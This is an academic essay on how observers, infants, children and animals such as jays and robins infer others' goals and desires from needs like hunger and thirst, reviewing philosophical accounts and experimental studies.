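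1. The dog's digging has some goal.
2. Digging in a riverbed is normally a way of reaching water.
3. The dog has no significantly better way of reaching water.
4. Reaching water is desirable.
5. No other outcome that meets conditions 2 and 3 is about as desirable.

The observer may then conclude that one goal of the digging is to reach water. If there were a stream ten metres away, the third premise would be false, and he would have to look for another goal, such as reaching a buried bone.

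The last two premises answer an objection. Someone who pours tea into a mug also moves her elbow and stirs the air, and her action is an efficient way of doing those things too. Without a premise about what is desirable, the argument would imply that each of these is her goal. Butterfill takes desirability to be objective, because if "desirable" meant whatever the agent desires, the observer would have to know her desires before he could infer her goal, and the argument would then have to appeal to mental states.

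In drive-based inference, knowledge of bodily needs can supply these premises. An observer who knows that the dog has had no water since yesterday has a reason, independent of custom, to think that it now wants water more than anything else in the riverbed. Without that knowledge, he can see that digging would be a good way to reach water, roots or a cool place to lie, but he has no grounds for choosing among them. The same reasoning explains why he cannot make sense of a hunger strike. Going without food is a real effect of pushing the plate away, but it is undesirable when judged by bodily need, so he cannot accept it as the woman's goal.

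The teleological stance also has difficulty explaining mistakes. When Maxi comes back for his biscuits and opens the empty cupboard, he is not taking an efficient route to them, so an observer who considers only the outcome and the actual circumstances cannot explain why he went there. Dennett's intentional stance, which he contrasted with predicting what a thing will do from its physics or its design, can explain it. The observer treats the agent as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given what it has seen, and what it ought to want, given its needs. The observer then predicts that the agent will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Maxi ought to believe that the biscuits are where he last saw them, so the observer predicts that he will go there.

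Hutto thinks this helps only with easy cases. If a thirsty man believes there is water in the refrigerator downstairs, we can predict that he will go down, provided he is rational. But an idealised rational agent has no character and no past, and we have to know a person's character and past in the cases where we really need an explanation. A drive-based observer can go a little further than Hutto's example suggests. He can allow for how long the man has gone without water and how far away the stairs are, but not for a promise the man made this morning.

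Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly, in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (2013), describe an observer who can predict some mistakes without representing beliefs. In their account, an outcome is the goal of a movement if the movement has the function of bringing it about. Roughly, this means that such movements have brought about that outcome before, and that this helps explain why the movement is happening now. A dog's digging has water as its goal if digging has led to water in the past and the dog digs now for that reason. The digging need not be efficient, so its goal can still be water even if the dog digs clumsily beside a stream it hasn't noticed.

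They add to this a simple substitute for belief, called registration. An agent registers an object at the place where the agent last encountered it, and acts as if the object were still there. This is enough to predict that Maxi will open the wrong cupboard, or that a thirsty man will return to a jug someone has emptied. It can't explain why a man who sees a jug of water refuses it because he thinks it is vodka, since registration relates him to the jug and its location but doesn't include what he thinks is in it.

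A function depends on the past, so Butterfill and Apperly's observer may be unable to identify it from a single scene. But that past consists of movements and their results, and it need not be the animal's own. Robinson and Berridge's rats had never experienced salt easing their need, but their run to the stick could still have had the function of getting salt if approaching signs of salt had helped earlier rats survive.

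### Interpreting a complete stranger

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Donald Davidson asked how one could understand a speaker without knowing anything about his language or beliefs. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Suppose a stranger assents to a sentence whenever there is water in front of him. The sentence may mean that there is water here or, if he mistakes water for gin, that there is gin here. The interpreter can't settle what he means without knowing what he believes, or find out what he believes without knowing what he means. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, and so takes the sentence to be about water.

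Butterfill objects that Davidson begins too late, with attitudes to whole sentences, and leaves out simple acts such as reaching for a mug or catching a ball. Davidson and Dennett both go straight from evidence about behaviour to beliefs and desires. Butterfill would put goals in between, because an observer can often identify a goal before identifying beliefs or desires. He notes that some ants build traps out of plant hair and fungus, then sting and carve up the large insects they catch. We can identify the ants' goal without crediting them with intentions. A person's goal then limits what their beliefs can be about. Someone stripping a nettle probably has beliefs and intentions about the nettle.

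If the stranger kneels and drinks, the interpreter has evidence that does not depend on translation. The stranger is probably thinking about the liquid, and if he has just walked for hours in the heat, he probably wants it because he is thirsty. That makes "water" a better-supported translation of what he says. His drinking can't show everything he thinks about the water, such as whether he believes it is holy. But the interpreter began with no information about the stranger's mind, and now he can start from thirst, a drive they both have.

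### That she seeks food, and why she eats

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Csibra and Gergely ask which outcome an action is for, Hutto asks which belief and desire led to it, and MacIntyre asks how it fits into the person's life. Tollefsen suspects that Hutto has shifted to a different question. A psychologist who thinks that children inherit their grasp of belief and desire could still agree that they learn from stories how to give rich explanations.

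Hutto's definition even allows an observer to find a reason without knowing any biography. When the stranger drinks, the observer can infer from the scene that he wants water and believes the liquid is water. Together, the desire and the belief explain why he drinks. Hutto claims only that an observer who had never been told stories would not understand them as a reason. That claim is about how the observer learned to understand reasons, so it does not count against drive-based inference.

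MacIntyre disagrees with the other side about a single question. He denies that one can identify human behaviour before knowing about beliefs and settings. Butterfill's counterexample is a push-up. Without ascribing any mental state, an observer can recognise one from the way the body moves and predict with some confidence that the person will soon be thirsty. MacIntyre could answer that the observer doesn't know whether the person is training, serving a punishment or showing off. That is true, but the person will be thirsty in all three cases, so the observer has identified something about the behaviour that doesn't depend on the setting.

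His later reply to another critic brings him closer to this position. Galen Strawson had objected that some people, himself included, do not experience their lives as stories. Abedi Renani and colleagues report that MacIntyre answered that people are seldom aware of the narrative structure of their lives, except when they have to make themselves intelligible to others or ask how their lives have gone. When a thirsty man drinks, he seldom has to make himself intelligible to anyone, but the woman who pushes away her plate may well have to. Hutto likewise thinks that we look for someone's story mainly when she seems to have broken a norm, such as the norm that hungry people eat.

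## Experiments with infants and children

Infants have heard few stories, but they can't say what they think an agent is doing, so psychologists infer it from how long the infants look at things.

### Looking time

An experimenter shows an infant the same event repeatedly until the infant's attention drops, a process called habituation. The experimenter then shows two altered versions of the event and times how long the infant looks at each. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches in the absence of first-person reaching experience*, explains that infants look longer when they detect a significant change in their surroundings. If the infant looks longer at one version, the infant probably sees it as the bigger change from the original, and the experimenter can infer something about how the infant understood the original event.

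A long look doesn't reveal what the infant was thinking. The infant might look longer at one version of an event because its movement is more interesting, so a careful experimenter also tests a second group of infants, for whom the same movements should not be surprising. Looking time also can't easily show whether an infant is reasoning about goals or desires. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with the question of why the chicken crossed the road. One answer is "to get to the other side", and another is "because it wanted to be on the other side". An infant who thought only about the outcome and an infant who thought about the chicken's wants would both look longer if the chicken turned back halfway.

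Some experimenters instead record where an infant looks before an action ends, which is closer to recording a prediction. Applin and Kibbe (2019) describe a study by Cannon and Woodward in which 11-month-olds watched a person repeatedly reach for one object rather than another. The infants then looked towards that object's location before the person reached again. In a study by Kochukhova and Gredebäck, six-month-olds looked ahead to a person's mouth as a spoon moved towards it, but not to the hair as a comb did. The spoon result does not show that infants inferred a goal from hunger, because they had more experience of spoons than of combs and could predict where a spoon would go without knowing that anyone was hungry.

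Nonverbal experiments with infants don't always replicate. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) repeated three published tests of this kind and fully replicated only one, which showed that two-year-olds are sensitive to what another person doesn't know. The tests were about understanding minds, so the failures aren't direct evidence against the research on goals, but they are a reason to be cautious about single results.

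### Jumping circles and reaching hands

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then removed the barrier and showed two new animations. In one, the small circle made the same jump, and in the other it went straight to the large circle. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump, so they seem to have expected the circle to take the shortest path now available. If they had learned only how the circle moved, the straight path should have surprised them more.

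Infants might also look longer at a jump because it is more interesting to watch than a straight line. Gergely and colleagues therefore showed a control group the same jump from the start, but without a barrier in the way. These infants had never seen a reason for the jump, and in the test they did not look longer at it than at the straight line. The first group had therefore probably connected the jump with the barrier.

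The same researchers later found this expectation in nine-month-olds, though not in six-month-olds. Liu and Spelke (2017) reported it in six-month-olds in *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions*. Either way, infants in their first year can expect an agent to act efficiently, which the teleological stance requires.

Researchers use such animations widely but know little about how infants interpret them. Revencu and Csibra, in *For 19-Month-Olds, What Happens On-Screen Stays On-Screen*, found that 19-month-olds treated events on a screen as separate from the room around them. This result doesn't undermine the finding about the circles, since infants can expect efficient action within a cartoon. But it doesn't show how much infants think a cartoon circle has in common with a person who needs food and water.

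In *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, Woodward (1998) showed infants an actor reaching for one of two toys, placed side by side, until the infants lost interest. Woodward then switched the toys' positions. In one test event, the actor reached to the same place as before and grasped the other toy. In the other, she reached to the new place for the same toy. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when she grasped the other toy, even though her arm moved exactly as it had before. They had apparently paid more attention to which toy she was reaching for than to the path of her arm. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker effect.

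When an inanimate object about the size of an arm touched the toy instead, nine-month-olds did not show such a pattern. Neither did six-month-olds when an object with finger-like parts grasped the toy. These results make it less likely that the movement simply drew the infants' attention to one of the toys. Many laboratories have since repeated the result with the reaching arm.

The actor in Woodward's study could reach either toy equally easily, so the infants could not have used efficiency to infer which one she was after. They had to rely on her choice between the toys, and having seen a choice appears to matter. Luo and Baillargeon (2005) showed infants of five and a half months a self-propelled box that approached the only object available. When they added a second object, the infants did not look longer if the box went to that one. An infant could reasonably think that the box had been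 heading for the first object without thinking that it preferred that object to one it had never had the chance to approach. An observer who knows that a dog is thirsty can expect it to go to water without seeing it reject anything, but the infants had no reason to think that the box needed anything.

### What effort reveals

Choices show which of two things an agent prefers, but in everyday life the two are rarely equally easy to get. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, asked whether infants can use the effort an agent makes to judge how much it values a goal. They assumed that an observer treats an agent as maximising utility, which is the reward of the state it reaches minus the cost of getting there:

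U(A, S) = R(S) − C(A)

Here S is the goal state and A is the action. Suppose reaching a triangle has a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, while reaching a square has a reward of 1 and a cost of 2. The utilities are 2 and −1, so the agent will probably go to the triangle, even though it is harder to reach.

The observer has to reason in the other direction, because he can see the agent's actions but not the rewards. Bayes' theorem gives the rule:

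P(R, C | A) ∝ P(A | C, R) × P(R, C)

After seeing an action, the observer judges a set of rewards and costs by how plausible it was beforehand and how likely it made that action. For example, suppose jumping a low barrier has a cost of 1, a medium one 2 and a high one 3. An agent jumps the low barrier for the square but refuses the medium one. If the agent is perfectly rational and gains nothing by refusing, the square is worth between 1 and 2 to it. The agent jumps the medium barrier for the triangle but refuses the high one, so the triangle is worth between 2 and 3. The observer should therefore expect the agent to choose the triangle when both are equally easy to reach. Liu and colleagues' model allows for some randomness in the agent's choices, so its conclusions are probable rather than certain.

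Three experiments tested this on 80 ten-month-olds. In the first, a circle faced barriers of three heights, and it jumped or refused in the pattern just described. The second used ramps of different steepness, to rule out the possibility that infants were judging only by distance or speed. The third used gaps of different widths, so that the circle never had to climb higher to reach the more valued target. In each experiment, the infants then saw the circle on level ground between the two targets, and it approached one or the other.

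| Obstacle | Infants | Mean looking time when the circle chose the target it had worked less for | Mean looking time when it chose the target it had worked more for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

In all three experiments, the infants looked longer when the circle chose the target it had worked less for. The circle had reached each target equally often and its jumps had taken equally long, so neither the number of visits nor the length of the jumps could explain the difference. Individual looking times varied widely, and each result is only moderately strong. The agreement across three kinds of obstacle is more convincing, and the researchers had fixed the design and analysis of every experiment in advance.

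It is less clear what the infants weighed against the value of a target. They might have thought about the effort the circle felt or about the physical force needed to move it, and Liu and colleagues could not tell which. In the third experiment, the infants had also watched a ball roll off the edge of each gap and shatter, so they might have judged a wide gap more dangerous rather than more tiring. If the circle faced greater danger for one target, an observer would still be right to infer that it valued that target more.

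Liu and colleagues mention that a hand reaching for an apple can indicate hunger, but their experiments did not vary hunger or any other need. The circle's targets were other cartoon figures, which jumped and made noises to attract it. Woodward's experiments and those of Gergely and colleagues did not vary a need either. These studies show that infants can attribute goals from efficiency, choice and cost, but did not test whether infants know anything about drives.

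An observer also can't tell from the effort an action takes why its goal is valuable. A circle that jumps a high barrier for food might be very hungry or might find that food delicious, the same ambiguity that an observer faces in Macmillan's cafeteria queue. An experimenter could test whether infants understand drives by showing them one figure that has just eaten and another that has not, then seeing whether they expect the hungry one to jump higher. The infants would need to know that eating makes food less valuable for a while, and research with much older children suggests that this may be hard for them.

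### Broccoli and crackers

Children in their second year can say little about what other people want, but they can hand over food when asked. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, used this to test 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each child tasted raw broccoli and small fish-shaped crackers, and 93 per cent preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods. With half the children she looked happy about the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and with the rest she did the reverse. Finally, she held out her hand midway between the two bowls, so as not to indicate either food, and asked, "Can you give me some?"

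Among the 18-month-olds who gave the experimenter food, 73 per cent gave the food she had liked. They did almost as well when she liked broccoli (69 per cent) as when she liked crackers (76 per cent). The 14-month-olds mostly gave her crackers, regardless of which food she had liked. This result comes from few children, because more than two thirds of the younger group gave her nothing. When she liked broccoli, only eight of them responded, and seven gave her a cracker.

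The ability seems to have been still new at 18 months. Repacholi and Gopnik divided the older group at its median age, a little over 18 months. Among the children whose experimenter liked broccoli, half of the younger ones gave the wrong food, compared with 8 per cent of the older ones.

The children might have remembered which food made the experimenter smile and offered it to make her smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger children would then have done the same, and that children seemed to find her disgust more entertaining than her pleasure. They also consider whether the children thought she was only pretending to like broccoli, but she really ate it and asked for food in a neutral voice. Together, these replies make it more likely, though not certain, that the older children were working out what she wanted.

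This is evidence for desire-state attribution, because the children had to represent a want that differed from their own. It is not drive-based inference in the full sense, because they learned which food the experimenter liked from her facial expression, and nothing suggested that she was hungry. Even a child who understood hunger perfectly would have needed to see her face to know which one she wanted, since broccoli and crackers are both food.

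Later studies differ on how well young children understand that people want different things. Kaminski (2024), in *Understanding others' preferences*, reports that Wright Cassidy and colleagues found that American three-year-olds could predict a person's choice from her preferences only when these did not conflict with their own, while four-year-olds could do so in both cases. German three-year-olds did better on a simpler task. Kaminski concludes that children in Western industrialised societies reliably have this ability by three or four. That is much later than 18 months, though predicting the choice of a character in a story is harder than giving a person food.

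Rakoczy (2010) describes a view on which children under four can ascribe something like desires but don't yet understand that desires are subjective, each belonging to one person's point of view. If this view is right, the broccoli result doesn't show that young children understand desires as subjective. Proft (2021) tested three-year-olds on tasks involving two people with incompatible desires, and on competitions. The children ascribed desires better than beliefs, which counts against the idea that the two concepts develop together. But in the competitions they struggled to choose the option they were supposed to want more.

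Children take longer still to understand what a person intends. In *Children's understanding of the subjectivity of intentions*, Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues (2025) tested 246 children aged four to seven in two studies whose design and analysis they had registered beforehand. In one story, a little pirate who collects treasure sees a coin on one island. While he is away, another pirate moves it to a second island. A storm comes up, and the little pirate ends up on one of the islands. The children had to say whether he had travelled there himself or the wind had driven him there.

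If the pirate landed on the island that now had the coin, the correct answer was that the wind had taken him there, because he thought the coin was on the other island. Children answered such questions reliably only from about five or six. Blomberg and colleagues had wondered whether the more complicated wording of earlier studies explained this, but simplifying the questions did not lower the age. A younger child who knew that the pirate wanted the coin might consider only where the coin was and conclude that he had sailed to it on purpose. Similarly, someone who knows only that a man is thirsty could conclude that he went to a spring on purpose when he actually found it by accident.

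### Knowing when someone will be hungry or thirsty

To infer a goal from a need, an observer has to know what produces the need and what relieves it. In 2000, Louis Moses and colleagues tested this by telling four- and five-year-olds about two characters. One had eaten a lot of food or drunk a lot of water a long time ago, and the other had done so recently. Neither age group was good at recognising that only the first character would want more. *What will you want tomorrow?* (Martin-Ordas and Atance, 2021) describes how this study distinguished desires that come from attitudes, such as wanting to keep playing with a dog because one enjoys it, from desires that come from the state of the body. Bodily desires are confusing because satisfying them makes them go away.

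Gopnik and Slaughter let children eat a snack until they were no longer hungry, then asked whether they had been hungry before it. Four-year-olds said they had, but three-year-olds did not. So a four-year-old can remember being hungry before a meal and still have trouble with Moses's story, which requires knowing how long ago another person last ate and what difference that makes.

Children find it harder to predict a need. In an experiment by Cristina Atance and Andrew Meltzoff, children ate pretzels, which made them thirsty. When asked whether they would want water or pretzels right now, most chose water. Most children in another group, who were asked about tomorrow, also chose water, although by then the pretzels would no longer be making them thirsty. Children who had not eaten pretzels beforehand preferred pretzels both for right now and for tomorrow.

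The thirsty children in Atance and Meltzoff's experiment could have been projecting their present state onto their future selves. When Caitlin Mahy later gave thirsty children water and asked them again what they would want tomorrow, they switched to pretzels. Adults also have difficulty with this task, so some of the error may persist after childhood. But the children might also not have understood that thirst passes.

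Martin-Ordas and Atance separated these explanations by making the experimenter thirsty instead of the child. They tested 144 children aged three to five. In the thirsty conditions, the experimenter told each child that she had just eaten a bag of salted crisps, was very thirsty and was not hungry. She added that she liked crisps more than water. After a short story, she asked the child to choose crisps or water for her, for now or for tomorrow. In the other conditions, she mentioned only her preference.

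When she was thirsty, the children chose water for her about as often for tomorrow as for now. When she was not, they chose crisps more often. This pattern did not change noticeably between the ages of three and five. Adults given the same task answered correctly. The children themselves were not thirsty from the crisps, so projecting their own thirst can't explain all of the error.

Mazachowsky and colleagues found that projection partly explains children's difficulty in predicting future wants. In their study, both the child and the experimenter were thirsty, and three- to seven-year-olds predicted what the experimenter would want the next day better than what they would want themselves. But they did not choose pretzels for either person more often than chance, so they had difficulty even when predicting for someone else who was thirsty.

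A child could also give all these answers by ignoring the word "tomorrow" and saying what the person wants now. This would explain why the children in Mahy's study chose pretzels once they had drunk, and why those in Martin-Ordas and Atance's study chose crisps for an experimenter who wasn't thirsty. The experimenter tried to prevent this by explaining "tomorrow" with pictures of a child going to bed and waking up. Preschoolers can sometimes think about later wants. Bélanger and colleagues found that five-year-olds could predict some of their adult preferences, such as coffee over a sweet drink. But children see every day how adults differ from them, whereas a change in thirst overnight is easier to miss.

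Martin-Ordas and Atance's result shows that young children can predict what someone wants from what they need. The children picked water for a thirsty experimenter even though she had said she preferred crisps. But she had told them she was thirsty, so they didn't have to infer it from the salt. In Moses's study, the children had to work out from a character's last meal whether he would be hungry, and they did badly. Preschoolers seem to understand that thirsty people want water before they can predict when someone will be thirsty.

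Children's vocabulary fits this order. In Repacholi and Gopnik's study, parents reported which of 37 words for internal states their children used. Children typically acquire these words between 18 and 24 months, and some describe physiological states, as "hungry" and "thirsty" do. The 18-month-olds used more words of this kind than the 14-month-olds. By three to five, children can also explain actions with such words. The answers that Martin-Ordas and Atance recorded include "because you are thirsty", but the researchers did not analyse these explanations, and the experimenter had just used the word "thirsty" herself.

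### Whether experience or stories explain the results

Infants might understand other people's actions because they have performed similar actions themselves. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up without help, look equally long at both of Woodward's test events. Experimenters can give them experience of picking things up with sticky mittens, which let them lift a toy by touching it. Liu (2021) proposes that very young infants already think of agents as putting effort into pursuing goals, but don't yet know that reaching makes something happen. If so, they could learn this by seeing a reach have an effect. Woo's work supports the idea that infants can infer the goal of a reach without having reached for things themselves.

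Experience of one's own actions could still make goals easier to recognise. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) describes how young infants who are strong enough to pull a blanket don't pull it to bring a toy within reach. When someone else opens a box with a toy inside, toddlers and older infants infer that the toy is the goal, but younger infants do not. The two abilities develop at about the same time. Learning to use one object to get another may help infants understand other people who do it, or both may depend on a more general ability to keep track of a two-step plan.

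The ten-month-olds in Liu and colleagues' study could not walk, leap or climb, so they hadn't learned about the circle's jumps by jumping themselves. But they had lifted their arms, balanced their bodies and watched other people move. Liu and colleagues allow that such experience could have taught the infants how effort and reward are related.

Stories are a less likely source, because an infant of ten or twelve months can't follow one about why someone climbed a wall, and the animations contained no words. Hutto can accept these results because his hypothesis is about understanding reasons, and even the children in the broccoli study only had to understand a desire.

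Repacholi and Gopnik's questionnaires also suggest that children can pass their test without talking about desires. About four in five of the 18-month-olds did not yet say "want" or any similar word, and those who did were no better at choosing the right food. Having siblings made no difference either. But the questionnaires recorded what children said rather than what they understood, so the children might still have learned something from hearing their parents talk about wants.

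Children seem to learn surprisingly little about hunger and thirst from experience. The five-year-olds in Moses's study had been hungry and then full several times a day for their whole lives, but they still had difficulty recognising which of two people would want to eat. This may be partly because parents provide meals and snacks at regular times, so children rarely have to work out when they will next be hungry.

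## Experiments with jays, robins and rats

Even the toddlers who handed an experimenter broccoli had grown up among adults who talked about wanting things. Jays, robins and rats have no stories, so if one of them can work out what another wants to eat, attributing at least that sort of drive doesn't require stories. But it is difficult to show that the animal has worked this out, because a jay that gives his mate the right food might only be responding to the way she begs.

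### Feeding a bird until it wants something else

Specific satiety is a reduced desire for a food just eaten while desire for other foods remains. A person who has had enough beef, for example, may still want pudding. Experimenters can use it to change which food a bird wants without starving the bird or teaching it anything. They let the bird eat its fill of wax moth larvae on one day and mealworms on another, and offer it both foods after each meal. If the bird takes fewer of whichever food it has just eaten, a general preference for one of them can't explain the difference.

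Ostojić, Shaw and colleagues (2013), in *Evidence suggesting that desire-state attribution may govern food sharing in Eurasian jays*, applied the method to seven pairs of Eurasian jays, which belong to the crow family. A male jay feeds his mate in the breeding season, so what he gives her may show what he thinks she wants. Each male watched from the next compartment while his mate filled up on one food. He had eaten only his ordinary diet, so he had no reason of his own to avoid either test food. When he could then feed her, he gave her less of the food he had seen her eat.

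A male could do the same without representing a desire if a female full of wax moth larvae begs less eagerly for them, because he could simply respond to her begging. But she would beg the same way whether or not he had seen her eat, so a male who relied on her begging should do equally well in both cases. Ostojić and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the female's meal hidden from the male, and the males no longer adjusted what they gave her. Her behaviour during the sharing was probably not enough to guide them, though with so few males a weak response to it could have gone unnoticed.

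Watching another bird eat larvae might also put a male off larvae himself, so the researchers let the males watch as before but then choose food only for themselves. Their choices did not follow the pattern of their gifts.

The design doesn't exclude the possibility that the males followed a rule about the meal, such as "give her what you haven't just seen her eat". Cobb (2013) quotes the researchers' argument that a male is unlikely to have learned such a rule from his mate's acceptance or refusal of his offers, given the difference between the seen and unseen conditions. Their reasoning seems to be that a male who had learned from her responses would also have used them when he had not seen her eat. But jays form long-term pairs, so a male could gradually learn over a season that a female who has just eaten larvae refuses more of them, and still be unable to adjust to a few refusals in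 a single session. The researchers called their results only a "crucial first step".

### When the male is full too

A male jay who gives his mate the food he wants himself will often give her what she wants too, because the two may have eaten the same things. In *Can male Eurasian jays disengage from their own current desire to feed*, Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2014) separated the two appetites by varying what each bird had eaten. They tested nine pairs, seven of which had taken part in the first study. Each male ate his fill of wax moth larvae on some days and mealworms on others. He could see his mate eat the same food, the other food or the ordinary diet. He then had 20 choices between one larva of each kind, and each time he could eat the larva he chose, store it or give it to her.

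The table gives the predictions for a male who has just eaten wax moth larvae. The predictions are reversed for a male who has just eaten mealworms, and each result combines wax moth days and mealworm days.

| What the female has eaten | If he follows only his own appetite | If he follows only hers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax moth larvae | Gives more mealworms | Gives more mealworms | Gave more of the food neither had eaten (p = 0.02) |
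| Mealworms | Gives more mealworms | Gives more wax moth larvae | No clear shift (p = 0.19) |
| Ordinary diet | Gives more mealworms | No shift | No clear shift (p = 0.43) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. The males had eaten the same meals in both, yet what they gave the female differed (p = 0.008), so something about her must have influenced them. Ostojić and colleagues also conclude that the males' own appetites held them back, since they did not fully cater to a female whose desire differed from theirs. The evidence for that is weaker because it depends on the absence of a clear shift in the second row, and nine males are too few for that absence to mean much.

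Ostojić, Cheke and colleagues (2016) later used this bias, in *Desire-state attribution*, as an argument against rule-following. People who judge what someone else wants are also biased by what they want themselves, whereas a rule such as "give her what you haven't seen her eat" should work the same way whatever the male has eaten. But a male can give his mate only a larva he has picked up, and in all three conditions the males mostly picked up larvae according to their own appetites. So a male could follow the rule perfectly when deciding whether to hand over the larva in his beak and still show a bias.

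The 2014 study had no condition in which the female's meal was hidden, so it relies on the first study to exclude begging. The experimenters could also have cued the males. They knew what the female had eaten, and for six of the males an experimenter held up the two larvae by hand and might have unintentionally moved one slightly forward. *Experimenter expectancy bias does not explain Eurasian jays' performance in a desire-state attribution task* describes a repeat of the original test with an experimenter who did not know which food the female had eaten. The males again gave their mates the food the females currently wanted. This rules out experimenter cues as the explanation in the condition where the male sees the meal, the only one the researchers repeated.

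### Hiding food from a thief

Jays also hide food for later, and other jays steal it. A jay that knew what a watching rival wanted could protect its stores by hiding whatever the rival was tired of. In *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017) first checked that this strategy would work. They let 16 jays of the two species eat their fill of one food and then watch a person hide eight pieces of that food and eight of another. The jays preferred to steal the food they had not just eaten.

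In the main experiment, nine scrub-jays and seven Eurasian jays each had 15 minutes to hide food in front of a watcher, choosing from 50 pieces of each of two foods. They hid relatively more of the food the watcher had already eaten its fill of. The effect was moderate, about half a standard deviation. They did the same when they had not seen the watcher eat, and the effect was if anything slightly larger. Behaviour reading predicts this, because a watcher that stares at the peanuts shows that it wants them whether or not anyone saw it eat. Ostojić and colleagues therefore concluded that the jays may have relied on the watcher's behaviour while they were hiding the food.

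This result is hard to reconcile with the first study. If a jay can tell from a rival's behaviour which food the rival is tired of, it is odd that a male cannot tell the same thing from his mate's behaviour. Ostojić and colleagues suggest that mates spend long enough together to infer each other's desires, while a jay may see a rival only briefly and has to rely on what the rival is doing. Alternatively, the caching result may not have been reliable.

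Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021), in *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, found reason to suspect this. The researchers included Ostojić and Nicola Clayton, who had worked on all the jay studies described so far. They originally wanted to know whether jays could combine what a watcher wants with what it can see. In their first experiment, seven jays could hide one kind of nut in two trays, one in the watcher's view and one behind an opaque barrier. A jay that combined both facts should use the concealed tray more when the watcher still wanted that nut. The median share of nuts in the concealed tray was 17 per cent when the watcher still wanted them and 50 per cent when it had eaten its fill of them. This difference was the opposite of the one predicted and could easily have been chance.

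A second experiment gave the jays one tray and two kinds of nut, and again their choices did not depend on the watcher's appetite or on what it could see. Amodio and colleagues then ran three more experiments to check whether the earlier effects were there. Two repeated a test by Legg and Clayton, in which jays had hidden more food out of view when another jay was present. The third repeated the 2017 test in which the jay sees the watcher's meal. The original effect did not appear in any of the three. Across all five experiments, four of the seven effects were opposite to the prediction, and the other three were in the predicted direction but much smaller than before.

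Amodio and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies probably overestimated the effects, or at least that researchers can't produce them consistently in the same or similar birds. They don't conclude that jays can't protect food in these ways. Each experiment had only about seven birds and could have missed a small effect. Many of the birds had taken part in the earlier studies and were about five years older. They had also found their stores untouched after every experiment, so they may have learned that a watcher in the next compartment never steals anything. However, an unpublished attempt to repeat the 2017 result had also failed, which counts against these explanations. Amodio and colleagues also report that when they analyzed the 2017 Eurasian jays separately, the effect was statistically significant only when the jays had seen the watcher eat. With seven birds, that could reflect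 a difference between the species or noise.

They treat food sharing differently, because the same males had shown the effect in several later studies and because a courting male has a lasting reason to please his mate. Those reasons are fair, but repeated tests of the same males can't show that other jays would behave the same way. When Amodio and colleagues wrote, no other laboratory kept Eurasian jays.

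### Robins in the wild

*Male New Zealand robins (Petroica longipes) cater to their mate's desire* (Shaw, MacKinlay and colleagues, 2017) reports the closest test in another bird, using 16 pairs of North Island robins in a sanctuary in Wellington, New Zealand. The researchers first gave each female about half a gram of either wax moth larvae or mealworms, then let her choose from both. The females took fewer wax moth larvae if they had just eaten some.

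Each male then went through four trials. His mate ate wax moth larvae or mealworms, either in front of him or while a researcher distracted him out of sight. Immediately afterwards, he chose six times between a wax moth larva and a mealworm, and could eat each one he chose, store it or take it to her. Males took their mates a smaller proportion of wax moth larvae when the females had just eaten those (p = 0.04). Whether a male had seen the meal made no detectable difference. Males also brought more food overall to mates that were incubating eggs.

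So the robins behaved as behaviour readers would, and we have no reason from this experiment to credit them with anything more. This doesn't prove that they were reading behaviour, since a male could use what he has seen when he can and rely on his mate's begging otherwise. A male might also have seen the hidden meal, but Shaw and colleagues think this unlikely because male robins normally chase their mates away from food, and none of them tried to.

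It is less certain which cues the males used. Before taking food, a female usually crouches and calls like a young robin. Shaw and colleagues think this begging may signal which food she wants, but the females moved about too much for anyone to measure it. The females can't have signalled by refusing food, because they accepted everything the males brought. In 61 per cent of the choices, the female was more than four metres away when the male picked up the food. He might have remembered how eagerly she came for the previous larva. If females do signal which food they want, their mates do not have to infer the need from its cause, much like the children whose experimenter had told them she was thirsty.

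### Monkeys and magpies

Studies of other species have not settled the matter. In *Azure-winged magpies' decisions to share food are contingent on the presence*, whether magpies shared food depended on whether the other bird already had some. Schino, Francesconi and Addessi (2025), in *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys?*, point out that a magpie without food may simply have tried harder to get some, which the experimenters did not control for.

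Schino and colleagues followed up a 2012 study by Yuko Hattori and colleagues, in which capuchins behaved like the jays. They shared less with a partner they had just seen eat, but a meal they had not seen made no difference. Schino's team tested 12 capuchins as possible givers in 278 sessions. For three minutes, the partner had banana, carrot or nothing, either in the giver's view or behind an opaque screen. The giver then received 150 grams of apple, and the partner had seven minutes to collect pieces of it through wire mesh.

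The givers looked more at a partner that was eating, so they had noticed the eating, but they shared the apple just as freely afterwards. Schino and colleagues got the same result when they analysed only the sessions most like those of the 2012 study. They conclude that the effect is either weak or sensitive to details of the procedure.

The choice of foods matters more here than they suggest. Hattori's monkeys had the same food in both phases, while these partners ate banana or carrot and then wanted apple. Because satiety is partly specific to the food eaten, a small meal of banana should leave the desire for apple largely intact. Even a capuchin that understood its partner's appetite might therefore have seen little reason to hold back. The jay experiments avoid this problem because they test which of two foods a bird will give, rather than how much.

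### The smell of hunger

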